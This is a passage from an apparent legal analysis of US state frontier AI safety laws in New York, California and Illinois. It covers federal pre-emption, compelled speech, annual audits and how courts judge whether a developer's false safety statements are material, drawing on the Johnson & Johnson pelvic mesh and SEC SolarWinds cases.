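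S10456 would stop developers from setting themselves easy frameworks, which the RAISE Act, like SB 53, allows. It would bring back the idea of unreasonable risk from the June 2025 bill, but an expert office would write the rules in advance, and developers could read them before training a model. Under the June bill, a judge would have decided whether the risk was unreasonable after a particular release.

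S10456 has no penalty clause but may not need one. The attorney general can already penalise a company for failing to publish a "compliant document", and a framework below the minimum would presumably not count as one. If a framework met the minimum, the company would have to follow it under the existing duty to comply, so the rules about the document would also govern the company's conduct.

The office probably cannot do this without the bill. Its current power is to implement the act, and since *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's courts have stopped agencies from making basic policy choices reserved for the legislature. The same limit applies to the "kill switch" that Hochul suggested in September 2026 the state could also require (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

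S10456 has not become law. In early June 2026, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S10456* (2026) listed it as before the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee. If it does not pass before the two-year session ends with 2026, it must start again.

### Federal pre-emption

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. The Trump administration has spent a year trying to pre-empt state AI laws, so far without a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the attempts. An executive order of December 11, 2025 directed the federal attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal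 Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which a federal scheme would pre-empt a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict.

None of these federal actions displaces the California or New York law by itself. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The Commerce Department missed its 90-day deadline to name the state laws it considered onerous, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). The Justice Department joined a legal fight over Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems, but the state rewrote the law before any court ruled. The Federal Trade Commission's theory would fit the frontier laws poorly, since they do not require particular outputs from a model.

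The main threat to the RAISE Act is pre-emption by Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets of the bill's pre-emption clause.

In exchange, the bill would create federal versions of most of those laws' provisions, some of them stronger. Large developers would have to publish frameworks and comply with them. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to set minimum requirements, and New York would have to do roughly the same by 2028 under S10456. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, and state attorneys general who opted in could seek them. The bill uses a different test for coverage, applying to companies with over $50 million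 in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed the bill pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. In November Trahan called instead for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stand. That version may do better in the House after Democrats take control in January 2027. Someone would still have to decide what counts as "more protective". New York's requirements for detail and for reports within 72 hours could reasonably qualify, but a state penalty of $1 million per violation would look weaker than a federal one that accrues daily.

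### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts are lenient when a state makes a business disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information about what it sells. They are usually much stricter about other compelled speech, and may require the state to show that the law is the narrowest means of serving a compelling interest.

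Developers would cite *X Corp. v. Bonta* first. A 2022 California law required large social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year on whether and how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. X, formerly Twitter, sued. The trial judge treated the reports as commercial disclosures and refused to block the law, but the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court disagreed in September 2024. It held that the reports were not advertising and that the law made companies give their opinions on contested subjects in categories the state chose. California later agreed not to enforce those provisions.

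SB 53 and the RAISE Act also make companies explain in public how they assess a category the legislature defined, catastrophic risk, so they may be vulnerable to a similar challenge. Another Ninth Circuit decision, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, is an even closer parallel. A few weeks before the X ruling, the court blocked a California requirement that online businesses write reports on whether their services could harm children, partly because it forced them to express opinions about that harm.

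But both of those laws concerned what people may see and say online, and the court saw them as pressure on companies to restrict lawful speech. A developer's framework describes how it tests and secures its own product. The harms at issue are mass deaths and billion-dollar damage, which makes the state's interest easier to defend. The required release date and contact address are plainly factual. The framework's account of thresholds is probably the hardest part to defend, because deciding when a model is dangerous involves judgment. A court might also ask why a confidential filing would not be enough, since both states already accept confidential summaries about internal use. The Ninth Circuit's rulings bind federal trial courts in California but not in New York.

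### Would the ban on false statements survive?

General law already forbids companies to deceive the public, so the ban on false statements in both laws takes away no right that a frontier developer had before. This is a fairly good defense against a First Amendment challenge but a weak one against pre-emption, so the ban may not be the part of either law most likely to survive.

The Constitution does not protect misleading commercial speech, and a system card that helps sell a model to businesses may well count as commercial speech. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court put even a company's public defence of conditions in its suppliers' factories in that category, because the company was making factual claims about its own operations to potential customers. A false statement about safety testing in a system card looks similar.

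The ban also covers non-commercial contributions to public debate, such as a chief executive's essay on AI policy or testimony to legislators. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the US Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to remove constitutional protection from speech merely because it was false. The court also requires public officials who sue for defamation to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth. The word "knowingly" in the June 2025 bill would have met that kind of standard. The present rule can penalise an executive who honestly but unreasonably believed a false statement, so the change that gave the attorney general less to prove also made the ban easier to challenge. A court could uphold the ban for system cards and refuse to apply it to an executive's essay.

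Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. It would preserve generally applicable laws that "do not target artificial intelligence developers". California's Unfair Competition Law fits that description, but the false-statement ban does not because it applies only to frontier developers. General deception law therefore gives Congress a reason to think it can remove the special ban without leaving lies unpunished.

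A state could reasonably argue that a duty not to deceive is not "new", but the sponsors' summary names the state laws without exempting any part of them, and a ban on false claims about a framework clearly concerns disclosure. The duty to comply may have a better textual argument for surviving, because it governs what a company does, whereas the bill covers disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. A judge who read "with respect to" broadly would still include that duty, because it depends on a framework that state law makes the company publish. Under a narrow reading, New York could lose its ban on lying about the skipped test while still being able to penalize the company for skipping it.

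## Illinois's SB 315: what an annual audit adds

In California and New York, the attorney general will usually learn that a developer skipped a test only if an employee reports it. Starting in 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor to check every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, 2026, after it passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5. California's SB 1047 and an early draft of SB 53 both included audits, and New York dropped a similar requirement during negotiations, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

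The rest of the law largely copies its predecessors, with the same kind of framework, the same duty to comply with it, and the same false-statement ban and good-faith exception. Where California and New York differ, DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds that Illinois generally took the stronger version, such as California's whistleblower protections and New York's $3 million maximum for repeat violations. But the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses California's looser wording for the framework, which does not require the detail that New York does. An auditor may therefore start from a framework that commits the developer to very little.

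### The gap in 2027

The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Illinois does not require a developer to write, publish or comply with a framework until January 1, 2028. The ban on false statements applies from the 2027 date. It should also cover claims about a framework that a developer published for California, because the act defines a framework simply as documented protocols for catastrophic risk. A developer that falsely claims in 2027 to follow that framework would break Illinois law.

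The attorney general might also try to penalise the broken promise, since the penalty for not complying with a framework has no delayed start. The developer would answer, probably with the better argument, that the legislature cannot have meant to penalise a developer in 2027 for breaching a duty that begins in 2028. So for one year, the ban on false statements may be the only sure way for Illinois to enforce a framework.

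### What the auditor checks and reports

SB 315 requires an audit of compliance with the whole section that contains the framework duty, including its rules on transparency reports and redactions and its ban on false statements. *Show Your Work* describes the audit more narrowly, as a check on whether a developer follows its own published framework. A full audit would also check whether the framework covers all ten required subjects and whether the company's public statements about catastrophic risk were true. The act gives no guidance on how to check those statements, and many auditors will probably look no further than the framework and the system cards. The audit does not cover incident reporting or whistleblower protection, which are in other sections.

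The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied". It must describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend improvements. It must also name the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, describe the method and the kind of information they reviewed, and include the lead auditor's signature.

An auditor could find that a developer had "substantially" complied with its framework when the developer was still subject to the law's penalties. Suppose a developer ran eleven of the twelve tests in its framework. An auditor could reasonably conclude that it had substantially complied, and might not consider the missing test a material deviation. The developer would still be liable for failing to comply with its framework, and the sentence "We followed our framework in full" would be false.

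The report must also assess the developer's "internal controls" in detail, including whether it has given senior staff the responsibility and power to carry out the framework. DLA Piper notes that the act does not define "internal controls". In accounting, the term means the procedures a company uses to catch its own errors and frauds, such as second signatures and records that staff cannot alter afterwards. An auditor who borrowed that meaning would ask whether anyone outside the team that wants to launch a model confirms that the tests took place, and whether the head of safety can stop a release. A less thorough auditor might check only that an organisation chart names someone as responsible.

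The auditor's findings on the company's internal sign-offs may be the most useful part of the audit report in a false-statement case, because the good-faith exception depends on whether it was reasonable to believe those sign-offs. If an auditor has already reported that engineers can mark a test complete without anyone checking, a chief executive who relies on those marks has a much weaker defence.

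### Who sees which version

| Reader | What the reader receives |
|---|---|
| Auditor | Unredacted versions of everything published under the act, and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit |
| Developer | The full report, which it must keep for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years |
| Attorney general and the state's emergency management agency | A redacted report, within 30 days of the developer receiving the full one |
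| Public | The redacted report and a high-level summary, on the developer's website, by the same deadline |

The state therefore receives no more of the report than the public does. It can ask for access, but the same redactions apply. The legislature still seems to have expected the state to get the full version sometimes, because the act exempts any unredacted report or auditor's working papers in the state's possession from freedom of information requests. The attorney general would presumably get them by subpoena or during a lawsuit, and the retention rule means the full report should still exist.

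The developer chooses the redactions, but only on the grounds that California also permits, which do not include avoiding embarrassment. A developer could justify redacting the details of a biological weapons test, but it would struggle to justify redacting the fact that the test was never run. The developer also writes the public summary, which is a statement about compliance with its framework. If the developer left the missing test out of the summary and wrote that the auditor had found no significant problems, it could violate the ban on false statements.

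Developers can also require an auditor to read documents on the premises and forbid them to take notes or make copies. These precautions make sense for material about weapons or model weights, but they may leave auditors with little in their working papers, so an attorney general who wants the test logs will probably have to get them from the developer. The audit report must describe the information that the auditor reviewed, so it should at least show which records to ask for.

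### After an adverse finding

In the earlier example, the developer that skipped its biological weapons test releases the model in March and writes in the system card, "We followed our framework in full." In the autumn the auditor asks for the test records, finds none, and lists the missing test as a material deviation. The developer receives the report on November 1.

This finding gives the attorney general most of what they need to show a breach of the duty to comply. It identifies the promise, the model and the omission, and it comes from someone who saw the company's records. It may not be enough by itself in court, where the company could object that the report is hearsay, a statement made outside court by someone it cannot cross-examine. The attorney general could call the lead auditor to testify, or use the report to find the relevant logs and engineers. The state's case would be stronger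 if the company's own summary admits the omission, because courts generally admit a party's own statements as evidence against it.

The finding also shows that the sentence in the system card was false, but not whether the company had reason to believe it in March. The auditor's explanation of the deviation might settle that. The company will have trouble showing good faith if the report records that a manager cancelled the test to meet a launch date, but it has a respectable defence to the false-statement claim if the report records that an engineer ticked the wrong box.

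From November 1 the company's position is much worse. It has 30 days to publish the report, but if an executive tells a conference on November 10 that the company follows its framework in full, she contradicts a document the company already has. She could still try to show that the statement was reasonable, for example if the framework exempts minor updates and the company has a careful written analysis of why this model was one. Disclosing the disagreement would be safer, because a claim of full compliance may mislead if it leaves out an auditor's contrary conclusion.

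Liability is less clear if the company leaves the March system card online unchanged. The ban applies when a developer "makes" a statement. The attorney general would argue that a company is still making a claim if it keeps it on its website after learning it is false. The company would reply that it made the claim once, in March, when it had no audit. No court has decided this question under any of the three laws.

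The audit also gives a developer more opportunities to violate the ban on false statements. Read literally, the ban covers what managers tell the auditor, so a manager who falsely insisted that the team had run the test could expose the company to another penalty. In Illinois, each violation after the first can cost up to $3 million. If a violation can count as "subsequent" without an earlier court finding, the maximum penalty for skipping the test, claiming in the system card that it was run, and repeating that claim once after the audit is $7 million. Illinois can separately penalize a developer for not having an audit.

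### What a clean audit is worth

A clean report helps the developer by giving its executives good grounds for saying that the company complied. An independent auditor's signed conclusion is stronger support than a colleague's assurance. If the conclusion turns out to be wrong, an executive who read the report and repeated its conclusion can cite it as evidence that she was honest and reasonable.

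The report would not protect her if she knew about the missing test. It would also be weak support for her claim if the company released the model after the audit ended, or if the methods section showed that the auditor had interviewed managers without opening a test log. It would be no defence to a breach of the duty to comply, which has no good-faith exception.

Developers will have some reason to prefer an undemanding auditor. SB 315 bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the audit's result. But the developer still picks the auditor and decides whether to rehire it the next year, and the act has no penalty for an auditor who does careless work.

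Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one. This is sensible advice, but a trial in 2027 that uncovers a skipped test puts the company's leaders on notice while the false-statement ban is already in force, even though the company need not publish the result. A company might commission the trial through its lawyers to keep the report privileged, but privilege would not hide the fact that nobody ran the test. The company would also normally have to give up the privilege to rely on a clean report in court.

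The auditor does not judge whether the framework is good. A developer with easy thresholds can pass every year, and an auditor may be unable to fail one with vague commitments. *Show Your Work* gives the example of "we may also solicit external expert input", a promise that a developer keeps whether or not it consults anyone. If such a developer advertised its clean audit as proof that its models were safe, the claim might be misleading, because the auditor never examined whether they were.

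### Who will do the audits?

Most of the opposition to SB 315 concerned the audits. When the bill reached a Senate committee in May 2026, the Republican leader, John Curran, said that nothing in it would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*). The sponsors responded with amendments that set out who could do an audit, what the report should contain and how developers could protect confidential information, and that moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028. Anthropic was among those who had asked for changes, and Curran later co-sponsored the bill.

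Two technology trade groups, NetChoice and CCIA, objected. In NetChoice's *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act VETO REQUEST*, Bos (2026) wrote that the audits would have to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" that do not exist for frontier model safety, and that nobody certifies auditors in the field. She asked Pritzker to veto the bill or strike the audit requirement. CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) asked Illinois to study the idea first, as Virginia had decided to do.

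Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that supported the bill, expected developers to turn to the four largest accounting firms. In *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, he added that they might instead use members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of small research organisations that includes METR.

Neither the accounting firms nor the evaluation groups are an obvious fit for the audits yet. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the accounting firms know how to check a company against stated controls but have not built frontier AI expertise into their methods. The evaluation groups have the expertise, but they test models and do not certify compliance. Both authors founded an AI assurance company and would gain from a new auditing profession, but their description is plausible.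 They overstate the act when they suggest that it forbids evaluators who have research relationships with developers. It forbids financial interests, and it is unclear whether a past contract to test a model counts as one.

The objection that nobody can do these audits is strongest where they require technical judgment. For example, there is no agreed way to decide whether a team tried hard enough to bring out a model's dangerous abilities. But an auditor can use existing methods to check whether the team ran a named test before a certain date, or whether the person who had to approve the release did so. How much of the audit is feasible by 2028 therefore depends largely on how concretely developers write their frameworks. Illinois could help with the technical judgments, and *Show Your Work* suggests that the emergency management agency issue non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit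 involves. The act does not make anyone responsible for writing the standards.

Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, objected to the cost for companies with few or no lawyers. The objection is weak for now because the audit duty applies only to developers with over $500 million in revenue. He also argued that more companies would pass that figure as the industry grew. That is likely, but a company that size can afford lawyers.

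Federal law could change the audit requirement before any auditor reports, because SB 315 sets no deadline for finishing the first audit. SB 315 lets developers satisfy the requirement by following a federal rule that the state has designated as equivalent, but only if that rule also requires comparable independent audits. Members of Congress have circulated a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would have the federal government license the auditors. The FRONTIER Act's pre-emption clause, by contrast, expressly covers state requirements for outside audits.

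## When a safety statement is material: California's pelvic mesh case against Johnson and Johnson

The frontier laws ban "materially" false or misleading statements, but none of them defines the word, and no court has yet applied it to a claim about AI safety. The most useful precedent is a medical device case, *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), in which the California Court of Appeal left in place a penalty of about $302 million against the company for playing down the risks of its pelvic mesh implants. The state won under general consumer law, without proving that any particular doctor or patient had believed the company.

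### What the company said about its mesh

Ethicon, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, began selling pelvic mesh in the late 1990s. Surgeons implant this plastic netting in women to treat urine leakage or prolapse, in which weakened muscles let the pelvic organs drop. Scar tissue grows through the mesh and fixes it in place. In some patients the mesh shrinks, wears through into other organs or causes lasting pain, and surgeons may be unable to remove it. Ethicon's head of medical affairs testified that the company knew of the long-term risks when it launched the products.

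Ethicon gave a milder account in the instructions it packed with each device. Until 2015 it warned users of its leakage devices about "transitory" irritation and "transient leg pain", but not about chronic pain. It then added chronic pain and said that surgeons might need to remove the mesh, without mentioning that removal might be impossible. It also claimed that the mesh did not degrade in the body, which the trial judge found false. In a 2008 brochure for patients, Ethicon called its main leakage device "clinically proven, safe and effective" and referred readers to the attached product information for "a complete description of risks", but the attachment left out nearly all the severe ones.

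Some of Ethicon's doctors had pressed for better warnings. In 2005, one medical director proposed fuller warnings for a prolapse device. Around the end of 2008 another, Meng Chen, suggested dropping the word "transitory" from a warning, after telling colleagues that the problems she saw in patients each day were "not 'transitory' at all". Ethicon made neither change. An attorney general investigating a false system card would look for internal emails like Chen's.

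### What the state had to prove

California sued in 2016 under the UCL and the False Advertising Law, which forbids advertising that a business knows, or with reasonable care should know, is untrue or misleading. After a nine-week trial without a jury, the judge ruled for the state in January 2020. The test under both laws was whether Ethicon's statements were "likely to deceive" the people they addressed.

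Ethicon wrote its instructions for doctors, so the judge had to decide whether they would mislead a reasonable doctor. The company's best argument was that surgeons already knew the risks from their training and experience, but its own files undermined this. In a presentation for sales staff, Ethicon had said that busy clinicians struggled to keep up with new research and that its representatives often told them things they would not otherwise have learned. Many doctors had also trained before the products existed. Even the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had called the complications "rare" in 2008 and reversed itself on the prolapse devices three years later.

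An AI developer might similarly argue that business customers and outside experts know how rough safety tests are. That argument would be weaker than Ethicon's, because customers and experts may well know that tests are rough in general but cannot know the result of a test the developer did not disclose.

Much of the case concerned omissions. In California an omission can be deceptive if it contradicts something the company said, or if the company had a duty to disclose the missing fact. Courts can find such a duty if the company owed the other party a special duty of trust, alone knew the important facts, actively concealed them, or told only part of the truth. The trial judge found both active concealment and half-truths. He wrote that Ethicon, in its list of risks, told "half the story—the benign half".

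According to its *Case Updates*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed a brief objecting that the trial judge had applied an "all risks" standard, under which companies would have to warn of every risk. The appeal judges concluded that his remark about listing all risks referred to federal labelling rules, and that he had applied the proper state test to Ethicon's written statements.

Ethicon also argued that the FDA had in effect approved some of the instructions by reviewing them and asking for changes. The appeal judges disagreed because the agency had checked whether the devices were equivalent to older ones, not whether the instructions were accurate. A developer should likewise expect little protection from sending its framework to a state office that raised no objection.

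Ethicon's last argument about the legal test was that the trial judge had ignored materiality. The California Court of Appeal found no earlier decision on whether a public prosecutor seeking civil penalties must prove it. The court assumed, without deciding, that the "likely to deceive" test requires materiality, and held that the judge's findings met that requirement because the hidden risks affected doctors' and patients' decisions. The frontier laws avoid this doubt by including the word "materially" in their text. A developer might therefore defeat an SB 53 claim by showing that a falsehood was trivial, but still have to argue over whether triviality is a defence under the UCL.

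### How the penalty reached $302 million

Neither consumer law defines a single violation. The trial judge counted each copy of the instructions, each brochure, each website visit and each sales event separately. The maximum was $2,500 per violation under each law, and one communication could break both. The judge chose $1,250, half of what the state had asked for, which produced these figures:

| Communication | Violations under the two laws combined | Penalty | Survived the appeal? |
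|---|---|---|---|
| Printed marketing material that sales staff ordered | 68,392 | $85.5 million | Yes |
| Instructions packed with devices | 66,343 | $82.9 million | Yes |
| Visits to the mesh website | 50,850 | $63.6 million | Yes |
| Field marketing other than health fairs | 47,629 | $59.5 million | Yes |
| Printed material that callers requested by telephone | 8,305 | $10.4 million | Yes |
| Lectures and training for doctors | 111 | $0.1 million | Yes |
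| Sales visits to doctors | 14,257 | $17.8 million | No |
| Sponsored meals | 14,228 | $17.8 million | No |
| Health fairs | 5,080 | $6.4 million | No |

The appeal judges removed the last three items, worth nearly $42 million, because the state had no evidence of what anyone had said. The state's accountant conceded that he did not know whether staff had discussed mesh at the meals. The state had shown that Ethicon trained its representatives to deliver uniform messages, but the judges held that this was weak evidence of what was said in any particular conversation months or years later. A state would have the same problem with a private briefing to an AI company's customer, unless someone kept notes or slides, but not with an AI executive's recorded conference talk.

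Ethicon wanted the court to count violations by the day, which would have made the total far smaller. The appeal judges instead looked to earlier advertising cases. In *People v. Superior Court (Olson)* (1979), a court had refused to treat every copy of a newspaper as a violation, because one advertisement in the *Los Angeles Times* could then have led to penalties of over $2.5 billion under each law. It allowed one violation per publication, plus one for each person who read the advertisement or responded to it. Later courts allowed every letter in a targeted mailing to count as a violation. Ethicon's material resembled the letters because the company aimed it at doctors who might implant mesh and patients who might need it.

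This method could make the UCL more costly for a developer than SB 53. Suppose a developer emails a false system card to 4,000 business customers in California. If each email counts as a violation, the maximum penalty is $10 million under the UCL, plus another $10 million if the card also counts as advertising. SB 53 allows up to $1 million for making a false statement, and a court would be very unlikely to multiply that by 4,000 to reach $4 billion. It is less clear how to count violations when the card is posted on a public website. The judge counted visits to Ethicon's mesh website, but its visitors were a much narrower group than the general public.

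The UCL also lists factors a judge may consider in setting the penalty: how serious, persistent and long-lasting the misconduct was, whether it was wilful, the number of violations, and the defendant's wealth. SB 53 mentions only severity. All of the UCL factors counted against Ethicon. The judge found that it had knowingly misled people for 17 years, and Johnson & Johnson was worth $70.4 billion.

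Ethicon asked for a lower penalty because it had vetted its warnings internally and externally, but the appeal judges thought the internal vetting tended to show that the misstatements were deliberate. An AI developer that relies on the good-faith exception faces the same difficulty. The record of a careful review helps show that a statement was reasonable, but it also shows what the reviewers had read before they approved it.

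Ethicon maintained that it had "responsibly communicated the risks and benefits" of its products, according to pharmaphorum's *J&J on the hook for $302m in pelvic mesh dispute*. California's highest court refused to review the case in July 2022, according to Johnson & Johnson's (2022) petition to the US Supreme Court, which declined to hear the case in February 2023.

### Competing tests of materiality

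Securities law, which protects investors, has the most developed test of materiality. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), TSC and its buyer had asked TSC's shareholders to approve the sale. The companies reported an investment bank's opinion that the price included a "substantial premium", but not that the bank valued part of the payment at about $3.50 a unit when the market price was $5.25. The lower court criticized them for publishing the good news and omitting the bad.

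The justices held that a missing fact is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that it would matter to a reasonable shareholder in deciding how to vote, meaning that it would significantly alter the "total mix" of information available. The fact need not be enough to change the vote. But it is not enough that a shareholder "might" consider it important, because managers who feared liability for every detail would bury readers in "an avalanche of trivial information". On the bank's valuation, the lower court had calculated a premium of only 2 percent on TSC's ordinary shares, while the companies had a plausible calculation, based on earlier share prices, that gave 14 percent. The justices left that dispute for trial.

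In *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court considered when information about an event that may never happen is material. A company had publicly denied merger talks that it was holding. The Court held that whether such talks are material depends on how likely the merger is and how much it would matter to the company. NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson, 485 U.S. 224 (1988)* describes this as probability multiplied by magnitude. The test suits catastrophic risk fairly well, since an unlikely event can still be material if it is large enough. However, it measures magnitude by the effect on the company. A catastrophe that killed thousands might well ruin the developer, but investors would be weighing the harm to the company rather than the deaths.

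In consumer law, materiality depends instead on a buyer's decision. The FTC (1983), the federal consumer protection agency, defined a material claim in its policy statement on deception as one that is likely to affect a consumer's choice of a product or conduct regarding it. The agency presumes that express claims are material, and treats claims as material if they significantly involve health or safety. It also presumes materiality if a seller knew, or should have known, that a claim was false or that buyers would need omitted information. Where no presumption applies, it may look for evidence such as a consumer survey or a higher price for products with the advertised feature. The FTC (2016) was still applying the same definition.

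The policy statement also covers puffery, which is praise too vague for anyone to rely on. The FTC generally does not pursue exaggerations that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. But context matters, and the agency once rejected a puffery defence for a television antenna advertised as an "electronic miracle" because the phrase made the other grossly exaggerated claims around it more believable.

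California's "likely to deceive" test resembles the FTC's, and also considers what the intended reader already knows. Unlike the FTC's test, it may not require separate proof that the falsehood was important, which would make it easier for the state to meet.

The investor and consumer tests differ most over long documents. Under the investor test, a warning on page 90 is part of the total mix of information. In *TSC*, the companies had prominently disclosed that the buyer owned 34 percent of TSC and had chosen half its directors, so the justices did not think it obviously material that two of those directors chaired TSC's board and executive committee. In the FTC's view, accurate text may not cure a false headline, and fine print may be insufficient, because many consumers never read that far. A developer that announces "No dangerous capabilities found" and explains the exceptions deep in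 a system card therefore has a better defence under the investor test than under the consumer test.

### Who reads a safety framework?

A state official may read a framework to decide whether to investigate, a business customer to decide whether to buy, and an investor to judge whether a release will be late. The public mostly reads about frameworks in the news. Peltz and Lawrence (2025), in *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, expect the law to affect other companies through the checks they make on their suppliers, which would make business customers an important audience.

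The frontier laws do not specify which of these readers counts. The best clue is in the opening findings of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which call for disclosures that give "the government and the public" timely and accurate information. A materiality test limited to buyers would fit this purpose badly, because most people whom a biological attack might kill have never bought anything from the developer. They may still want to contact a legislator, and an official may want to demand the test records.

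A developer could answer that "materially false or misleading" closely resembles the wording of securities rules, so the legislature must have meant the investor test. That resemblance is a reasonable argument for borrowing the "substantial likelihood" standard, which would protect companies from penalties for trivial errors, but a poor one for judging importance from an investor's perspective, since investors have no special place in a law about public safety. The most sensible reading combines the securities standard with California's approach to audiences. A court would ask whether there was a substantial likelihood that a reasonable member of the statement's intended audience would consider the truth important. That audience might be officials for a letter to a state agency, technical experts for an appendix of test results, and the public for a blog post.

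Under the RAISE Act, a developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the change and justify it. If deleting a promise would be a material modification, the attorney general can argue that falsely claiming to have kept that promise is also material.

### Five invented statements

The five statements below and the facts around them are invented. For each one, we assume that the attorney general can prove what happened inside the company.

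"Safety is our priority" is puffery under every test. Internal messages showing that managers cared more about launch dates would hardly turn the slogan into a factual claim. The state would have a stronger case if the company had written "Safety is our priority, so outside experts test every model before release," because the promise about experts is either true or false, and the slogan makes it more persuasive.

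The statement "This model does not reach our high-risk threshold" is almost certainly material. The FTC would presume it material because it is an express claim about safety. Investors would care because a model that reached the threshold might need months of work before release. Business customers would care because extra safeguards might restrict how they could use it. The developer's better defence is that the statement is an opinion. Under the FTC's policy, an opinion can still be deceptive if the speaker does not honestly hold it or misrepresents its basis, so a memo in which the safety team concluded the opposite could decide the case. Without such evidence, the dispute would be about whether the state can prove a technical claim false.

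Whether "We followed our framework" is materially false depends on what the company failed to do. If it published its yearly review two days late, the statement is false but few readers would care. Officials and the public would care if it had skipped the biological weapons test, because they cannot inspect the company's records and the company has in effect assured them that they don't need to. Ethicon gave patients a similar assurance when it called its list of risks complete. The state's case is less certain under a strict investor test. The possible fine is small for a large company, so the state would need to show that the truth would have affected something larger, such as the release date or a major contract.

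Wrong test scores are the hardest false statements to classify as material or immaterial. Suppose a system card reports that a model solved 12 percent of a set of virology problems when it actually solved 21 percent, and the developer's framework requires new safeguards at 50 percent. An investor would probably ignore the difference. A biosecurity expert might not if the previous model had solved 10 percent, because the true score would be about double that. If the card reported 48 percent and the true score was 52, the error would be smaller but plainly material, because the true score would have required the safeguards.

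The company might reply that a four-point gap is within the test's margin of error, but that would not settle whether the gap is material. In 2011, the Supreme Court held that a drug manufacturer could not treat reports of side effects as immaterial merely because they did not show a statistically significant increase in risk, according to Proskauer's *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Lines Materiality Test*.

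The last statement, "The model scored 38 percent, below our limit of 50," is true, but the company does not mention that it ran the test again with better prompts and the model scored 55 percent. Ethicon told the same kind of half-truth. The company has a weak position under the California cases because it reported one result and only its own staff knew about the other. Under the investor test, the second score would significantly alter the total mix of information for anyone trying to judge whether the model was under the limit.

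The company's best defence would be that the second run was invalid, for example because the grading software had accepted wrong answers. The omission might then be immaterial, just as omitting the bank's lower valuation in *TSC* might have been if the premium was substantial anyway. If a developer published both scores and explained why it trusted the lower one, the state would have little to call deceptive, even if outside experts found the explanation weak.

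## Proving a technical claim false: the SEC's case against SolarWinds

California could show that Ethicon's warnings were misleading because its head of medical affairs testified that the company had known of the risks. A state that sues over an AI safety claim may have no such witness. The claim may rest on a test that experts interpret differently, or describe a practice that the developer usually but not always followed. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) met similar problems when it sued the software company SolarWinds over its statements about computer security. The SEC filed the case in October 2023, persuaded a judge to let one part proceed, and dropped the case in November 2025 before trial.

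### What SolarWinds published and what its staff wrote

SolarWinds makes software that companies and government agencies use to monitor their networks. In 2020 hackers, probably working for Russia's foreign intelligence service, hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' main product, Orion, which gave them potential access to thousands of the company's customers. SolarWinds discovered the attack that December.

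SolarWinds had kept a "Security Statement" for customers on its website since before its stock market listing in 2018. According to *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues, 2025), the statement described the company's password rules, limits on who could reach which systems, methods for developing software securely, and use of the Cybersecurity Framework, a set of guidelines from the federal standards agency NIST.

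The SEC compared these claims with internal documents. Its complaint quoted an engineer who had called the company's remote access "not very secure", and a presentation by Timothy Brown, the head of security, that described access to critical systems as "inappropriate". It also alleged that a server the company used to distribute software had the password "solarwinds123". The SEC sued Brown personally, the first time it had brought a cybersecurity case against a security chief.

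### Which claims survived

SolarWinds asked the court to dismiss the case at the outset. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether the alleged conduct would break the law. On July 18, 2024, Paul Engelmayer, a federal trial judge in Manhattan, dismissed most of the claims.

| What the SEC challenged | Ruling | Judge's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about access controls and passwords in the Security Statement | Went ahead | The alleged practices differed materially from the published claims |
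| Praise for the company's security in press releases, blog posts and podcasts | Dismissed | Puffery |
| Warnings about hacking in filings before the attack | Dismissed | The company had warned investors plainly enough that its systems were vulnerable |
| The December 2020 notice to investors about the attack | Dismissed | The company was still investigating, and the SEC relied on hindsight |
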